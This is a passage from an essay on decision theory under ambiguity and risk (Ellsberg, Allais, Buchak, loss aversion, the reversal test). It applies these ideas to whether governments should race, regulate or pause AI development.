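Ellsberg's player would even pay not to learn whether the ball is yellow. If she bets on "black or yellow" without learning this, her worst-case chance of winning is two thirds. If she learns it first, she will switch to red when the ball isn't yellow, and her worst-case chance falls to one third. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who refused to look at data for this reason should be embarrassed. They also find it odd that disliking ambiguity should lead someone to refuse information, since the usual reason for disliking ambiguity is that it means a lack of information.

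The same thing can happen with AI safety tests. Suppose a government uses maxmin expected utility in the worked case. It gives state 3 (AI is safe only if nobody builds it) a credence of exactly 4% and state 4 (catastrophe whatever people do) exactly 1%. The other 95% is split between states 1 and 2, but the government is unsure how, and thinks state 1 (AI is safe whatever people do) could have anything from 35% to 95%. Regulating works in both states, so it scores 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 however the 95% is split. Racing scores 35 in the worst case and pausing scores 59.4, so the government regulates.

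Scientists then offer a free test that will show whether state 1 is true. After good news, the government would race. After bad news, it would have to consider an estimate that gives state 2 no chance and makes regulation useless, so it would pause. Racing after good news and pausing after bad news scores 73.4 in the worst case, which is less than 85.5, so a government that foresaw this would refuse the test. If it instead took the test, raced after good news and regulated after bad news, it would score at least 89 and never end up worse off than if it had regulated without the test. A government that maximized expected utility using any single estimate from the same range would accept the test.

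### Keeping to the plan

Buchak agrees that the woman who pays the dealer is irrational, but denies that her attitude to risk is irrational, because a person with the same attitude can make choices over time differently.

On one view, a person is a series of selves, each of whom can choose only for the present. The woman who refuses the payment is then like two people who each do their best, given what the other will do, and get a result neither wanted. Economists don't usually call either person irrational. On the other view, one person persists through time and can make a plan and carry it out. The woman would then accept the payment, hear the news and take the million as planned. Buchak thinks nobody has good reason to combine the first view with a complaint that the woman missed a better plan, because on that view nobody could have chosen that plan. She acknowledges that a theorist who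 insists on both has to reject her theory.

*Money-Pump Arguments* answers a similar defence by distinguishing a person's initial choice from her preferences. Turning down the payment may well be the woman's best choice, given how she will behave later. But the only thing keeping her from the better plan is what she herself will want later, so something is wrong with her preferences. Gustafsson uses a related argument in a separate paper, *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, to conclude that Allais and Ellsberg choices are irrational.

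Keeping to a plan also has a drawback. Suppose that Ellsberg's player will hear whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bet on red or black for $100. Before the draw, she can pay a fee to win $100 on yellow too. If the fee is $30, she pays it, because "black or yellow" is then worth $36.67 in the worst case after the fee, while betting on red without paying is worth $33.33. If she keeps to her plan, she later bets on black. If the fee is $40, she doesn't pay it, and she later bets on red. She hears the same news and faces the same bet in both cases, but she chooses differently because in one of them she has paid a fee that she can't get back. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that economics teachers spend a lot of time teaching students not to do this.

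The economist Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these oddities result from a trade-off. A theorist might want people to be free to have any attitude to ambiguity, to consider only what can still happen, and to carry out their earlier plans. She can have any two of these in full, but not all three. On his account, the player who refuses information values it, but values being able to commit herself more. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that commitment makes sense against an opponent or a craving for cigarettes, and the player has neither. Siniscalchi thinks they are expressing their own taste. If the player has thought it all through and still isn't embarrassed, he sees no standard of rationality by which she should be.

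Siniscalchi's reply is reasonable for a player who risks only her own money. Governments differ because they really are a series of different people, and the public is harmed by a bad sequence of decisions. But governments can also commit themselves in a way that a player with an urn can't. A law that set the response to each test result in advance would let the government in the example accept the test and raise its worst-case score from 85.5 to 89. The law would work only if later officials couldn't easily repeal it after bad news.

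### Arguments that don't involve time

Pettigrew, who used Buchak's rule in his argument about extinction, has also argued that only expected utility is rational. He treats the score a person gives an option as an estimate of how good the option will turn out to be. Buchak illustrates his argument with a coin toss. A bet on heads or on tails pays 100 if it wins and nothing if it loses, and not betting gives 50. A person who follows expected utility scores all three options at 50. A person with r(p) = p² scores each bet at 25 and not betting at 50. One bet will turn out to be worth 100 and the other 0. The squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first person and 6,250 for the second, so the second person's estimates are worse however the coin lands.

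Buchak answers that the second person cares more about overestimating a bet that pays nothing than about underestimating one that pays 100. Buchak also thinks that scores are for ranking options, not for predicting their results. That seems right to me for the choice itself, since the risk-averse person still chooses not to bet, and no available bet would have been better in every outcome. Buchak accepts that her theory gives up the idea that people should try to estimate the value of their options accurately in the ordinary sense.

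Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue, as a different objection in *No escape from Allais*, that Buchak's rule applies only when outcomes include everything a person cares about, and that it then struggles to produce the usual Allais choices. Winning a million dollars isn't a complete outcome, because the winner may still fall ill or live a long and happy life. When the calculation includes those possibilities, gamble B no longer has the certainty that led people to choose it.

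### When nobody can justify a probability

The objections so far concern whether a person's choices are consistent. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that rationality also requires people to have grounds for their beliefs. Someone could ignore all the evidence, be certain that smoking is harmless, and still satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but most people would call her irrational.

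Gilboa and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a lecture called "Cydophines and Abordites". Before it starts, an audience member doesn't know whether the words refer to enzymes, grammatical structures or mathematical objects. Savage's theory requires her to act as if she assigned a probability to the claim that all cydophines are abordites. She could pick 72.3% without contradiction, but they think it would be irrational to pick a number arbitrarily and then rely on it.

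Their more serious example is a government deciding whether to go to war with a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about the probability, and the best decision would be different at 90% than at 20%. Gilboa and colleagues think the government can't justify a war with a probability it chose only to satisfy the axioms. It could default to peace unless it has good reasons for war, or it could admit that it doesn't know and plan for the worst case. Neither is perfectly rational, because relying on a default can excuse a bias towards the status quo and planning for the worst case violates the sure-thing principle. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that some decisions have no perfectly rational answer, only more and less rational ones.

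This defence covers some people's ambiguity about AI but not everyone's. Stewart cites the effects of slowing AI research as an example of a hard question, since a slowdown might help prevent extinction or might merely delay improvements in millions of lives. Someone who says 10% only because an interviewer asked for a number is in much the same position as the person at the lecture. But someone who has studied the subject for years and would bet at those odds would be ignoring what she knows if she refused to use the number.

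Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer another explanation of Ellsberg's results, which helps to separate sensible caution from error. In ordinary life, it is wise to be suspicious of a stranger who offers a bet with unknown odds, because he may have arranged them in his own favour. People carry this habit into the laboratory, where it is a mistake because nobody has rigged the urn. In AI policy, the same suspicion is sometimes justified. A company that wants to release a system knows more about its faults than a regulator does and can choose which test results to publish, so the regulator has good reason to distrust a gap in the evidence. That reason does not apply to the question of whether slow development would be safe, because nobody has chosen the answer in order to mislead.

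### Do people stand by their choices?

Psychologists and economists have tried the regret test on people. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) gave students Allais's and Ellsberg's problems. Students who violated the sure-thing principle then read a written defence of it, and those who followed it read an argument for violating it. Most students kept their original choices, and violations were about as common afterwards as before.

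Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) had participants read general rules for choosing between lotteries, including a close relative of the sure-thing principle, and decide which ones they wanted their own choices to follow. Participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers showed them the conflict and let them change their choices, give up the rule, or leave both as they were. Most participants endorsed the standard rules, and those shown a conflict changed their choices much more often than they gave up a rule.

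The two experiments point in different directions, perhaps because Slovic and Tversky's students were defending a choice against an argument, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants were defending a rule they had already accepted. Both designs can influence the answers, since people dislike backing down and dislike appearing inconsistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck's lotteries also had known odds, so their results are better evidence that Allais choices are mistakes than that Ellsberg choices are.

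Some researchers think many apparent attitudes to risk are really the result of finding a problem hard. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) asked people what various lotteries were worth to them, then how sure they were of their answers. People who were less sure responded less to changes in the probability. Their answers were near the middle of the range, so they overvalued unlikely prizes and undervalued likely ones. Economists usually explain that pattern as a preference.

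Ryan Oprea (2024) compared lotteries with versions that carry no risk. In a typical lottery, 10 of 100 boxes hold $25 and the rest are empty, and the participant wins the contents of one box drawn at random. The riskless version, called a "mirror", pays the average of all 100 boxes for certain, which is $2.50 in this case. Anyone who can do the sum should therefore value the mirror at $2.50. But participants misjudged mirrors in much the same way as lotteries, and those who misjudged one tended to misjudge the other.

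Dániel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Oprea's data and found that about three quarters of the participants made at least one mistake on questions checking that they understood the instructions. The typical participant who made no mistakes valued the mirrors correctly and still showed the usual pattern with lotteries. Oprea's results are therefore weaker evidence than they first seemed that risk attitudes are only confusion, but they do show that confused people can appear to have them.

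### Choices made only once

A money pump can reveal a conflict in someone's preferences even if no one could exploit it, as with extinction, where humanity won't face the gamble twice and no dealer could charge it a fee for changing its mind. The argument is strongest when a decision has several steps and people learn something between them. AI policy often has this form, because governments can run tests, wait, and decide again before each release. If someone had to choose once between racing, regulating and pausing, with nothing more to learn, neither the money pump nor the refused test would be relevant. The case against her risk attitude would then rest on the sure-thing principle itself, which she disputes.

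The experiments involved small sums and quick results, and nobody has shown that people who are cautious about $25 are cautious about extinction for the same reasons. Still, the chance of an AI catastrophe is harder to think about than ten boxes out of a hundred, so there is more room for confusion. If Enke and Graeber are right, a person may react much the same way to a 1% risk and a 10% risk because she finds both hard to think about. It would help to ask her whether she would still want a pause if the risk were 1%, or one in a million. If she says yes each time, she may be following maximin deliberately, or she may not be responding to the numbers. She is the best person to say which after seeing her answers side by side.

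### Biases that can pass for principles

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 that losses count about 2.25 times as much. Suppose someone in the worked case treats the present world, worth 60, as her starting point and multiplies every loss from there by λ. Racing then scores 36 − 6λ, regulating 28.8 − 2.4λ and pausing −0.6λ. At λ = 2.25 the scores are 22.5, 23.4 and −1.35, so she regulates. Without loss aversion (λ = 1), she would race.

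Now suppose she has heard so much about the benefits of AI that she treats fast success, worth 100, as her starting point. Every other outcome is then a loss, so λ multiplies them all equally and racing wins at any λ. The outcomes and probabilities haven't changed, only her starting point. It is hard to see how that could justify a different policy, so loss aversion of this kind looks like an error. But someone can reach the same verdict as a person who is loss-averse from the present world, without any error, because she thinks extinction is very bad. Valuing catastrophe at −75 has the same effect as multiplying losses from the present world by 2.25, and she may hold that value on reflection whatever her starting point.

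Status quo bias makes an arrangement seem better because it is already in place. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser (1988) asked people how to invest an imaginary inheritance, and found that more people chose an investment if the money was already in it. Like ambiguity aversion, this bias can favour either a pause or racing, depending on which one a person sees as the status quo.

Optimism is the bias that critics of AI companies mention most. People typically expect to suffer fewer misfortunes than others in the same position, which can't be true on average. NASA's managers were far more optimistic about the shuttle than its engineers were. But supporters of a pause can be optimistic too, for example about how well governments would enforce it or how soon they would lift it.

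Self-interest can change a person's estimates without her noticing. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the same documents from a lawsuit over a road accident and randomly assigned one person in each pair to each side. Those on the plaintiff's side predicted that a judge would award about $18,500 more than those on the defendant's side predicted. The gap was about $7,000 when people learned which side they were on only after reading the documents. An executive who would make a fortune from AI has read all the evidence while already on one side. So has a campaigner whose organisation depends on donors who fear AI, or a company that would benefit from rules its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

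None of this shows that a particular person is wrong. A biased person can be right, and each bias can favour either policy, so accusing the other side of bias does little to show which policy is better. Knowing about these biases is most useful for checking one's own reasoning.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord (2006) proposed the reversal test, a way to detect status quo bias, in a paper on whether people should use technology to raise human intelligence. If someone thinks that increasing something would be bad and that reducing it would also be bad, she believes the present level is at or near the best one, and she should be able to explain why. If she can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

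For a pause, the quantity in question is how capable AI systems are. A supporter of a pause thinks that more capable systems would be bad on balance. The test is whether she would also withdraw the systems that companies released in the last two years. If she would, her position is consistent. If not, she needs a reason to think that AI capability happens to be at the right level now.

Someone who supports a pause but wouldn't withdraw existing systems has some good reasons for treating the two differently. People have used the existing systems long enough to learn a good deal about their dangers, but nobody has used the next ones. Withdrawing existing systems would also disrupt businesses that rely on them, and Bostrom and Ord accept such disruption as a legitimate reason to keep the status quo. And if more capability brings a risk of extinction while less capability doesn't, the two changes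 aren't alike. So a pause passes Bostrom and Ord's reversal test when it is based on concern about untested systems, but does much worse when it is based on a general feeling that technology has gone far enough.

Opponents of a pause face the same question about speed. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 27% said that the current speed of progress, rather than a slower or faster one, would make them most optimistic about the future. Chip supplies, investors' moods and competition between a few companies determine the current speed. Since none of these is directed at the safest pace for humanity, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the current speed were the best one.

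Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test, which deals with the difficulty of making a change. Suppose a new training method would double the speed of AI progress, so the government introduces rules that keep it at today's speed. Some years later the method stops working, and AI will advance at half of today's speed unless the government repeals the rules. Someone who would keep the rules doesn't think slower progress is worse, so if she opposes slowing AI today, her objection must be to the trouble of introducing rules. Someone who would repeal them does prefer today's speed to a slower one, but still has to explain why it is better than a faster one.

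Passing the test shows only that a person has a reason, and the reason may still be a bad one.

### Taking risks for other people

A patient with a serious illness has the right to refuse an experimental drug because she hates unknown risks, or to take it because she enjoys a gamble. But a regulator who banned the drug for everyone because he hated unknown risks, or forced everyone to take it because he loved gambling, would be acting on a taste that the people affected might not share. Showing that an attitude to risk is rational does not show that anyone may act on it when other people bear the consequences.

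A decision-maker's own attitude to risk isn't enough to justify a choice that affects other people, and this restricts both sides of the AI debate. A company head can't justify racing by saying that he is willing to take a 10% chance of dying, because he is taking it for everyone. A government can't justify a pause only by saying that its ministers dislike ambiguity, because patients who might have lived will bear the consequences. Many people feel that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and if they are right, imposing a risk needs a stronger justification than forgoing a cure. But a government that bans work on a cure is actively blocking help as well as failing to provide it.

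Gilboa and colleagues describe a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborn babies. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows the exact probabilities. Some babies will die whatever she decides, and she will have to face their parents. Citing an arbitrary probability or her own temperament would not justify her decision to them. She could tell them what the evidence was, why she gave more weight to one kind of error, and what she did to learn more. Refusing information would be especially hard to defend. A man may decline a genetic test because he would rather not know his future, but an official who declined a free safety test of the vaccine because she would rather not know the result would be wronging other people's children.

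Even a government that calculates expected utility for a gamble on extinction imposes an attitude to risk on its citizens, and it has to defend that attitude like any other. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that governments should largely ignore risk in public investments because each taxpayer bears only a tiny share of any loss. Their argument applies only to losses that people can share and that don't coincide with other losses. Extinction meets neither condition, since every person loses everything at once.

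### Rules for deciders who make mistakes

Some defenders of precaution, and some defenders of innovation, don't need to settle whether an ideal person could hold these attitudes. They see their principles as rules for institutions whose members are fallible or biased, much as a speed limit is a rule for drivers who overestimate their skill. They judge these rules by how well things go when real people follow them, and don't offer them as theories of rational choice. Peterson's proofs that the precautionary principle conflicts with other axioms therefore do little to undermine this view.

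The worked case shows how such a rule could help. Suppose a company is too optimistic and always halves the credence in state 2, where AI is safe only if people build it slowly, and a regulator is too pessimistic and always doubles it. As in the section on the proactionary principle, a decider with a default leaves it only for a policy that scores at least 5 points more.

| True credence in state 2 | Better policy | Company, no default | Company, regulating is the default | Regulator, no default | Regulator, racing is the default |
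|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Race | Race | Race | Race | Race |
| 6% | Race | Race | Race | Regulate | Race |
| 12% | Regulate | Race | Regulate | Regulate | Regulate |

Without a default, the optimistic company and the pessimistic regulator each make one mistake. A precautionary default corrects the company's mistake, and a proactionary default corrects the regulator's. The wrong default makes things worse. If racing were the company's default, it would keep racing until the true credence reached about 29%, although regulating is the better policy from about 10%. Somebody could therefore consistently support the precautionary principle for companies and the proactionary principle for agencies. If an industry captured its regulator, as More worries, the agency would have the company's bias and need the company's precautionary default.

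The number of deciders also matters. Suppose that five companies each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If each can release the system alone, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, and it affects well-meaning companies as much as reckless ones. If release required three of the five to agree, the chance would fall to about 6%. Vetoes can cause the opposite error. If five agencies could each veto a safe and valuable system, and each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that the system would be blocked would also be 67%.

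People can sometimes check such rules against experience. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, the US Congress required companies to prove that new drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs and had cost patients more than it had saved them. Other economists found that the number had also fallen in Britain, which had no such law, so the law explained only part of the drop. Economists still disagree about the evidence, but both sides know roughly what evidence would count.

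A rule meant to prevent extinction will never build up a record like that. If it fails, nobody will be left to study the failure, and if nothing happens, people can't tell whether the rule worked or there was never any danger. They can study its parts instead, such as how often companies' safety forecasts are right, how many deliberately planted faults a test catches, and how long agencies take to approve systems that later prove harmless. That would show whether the deciders tend to be too cautious or too permissive, and so which default they need.
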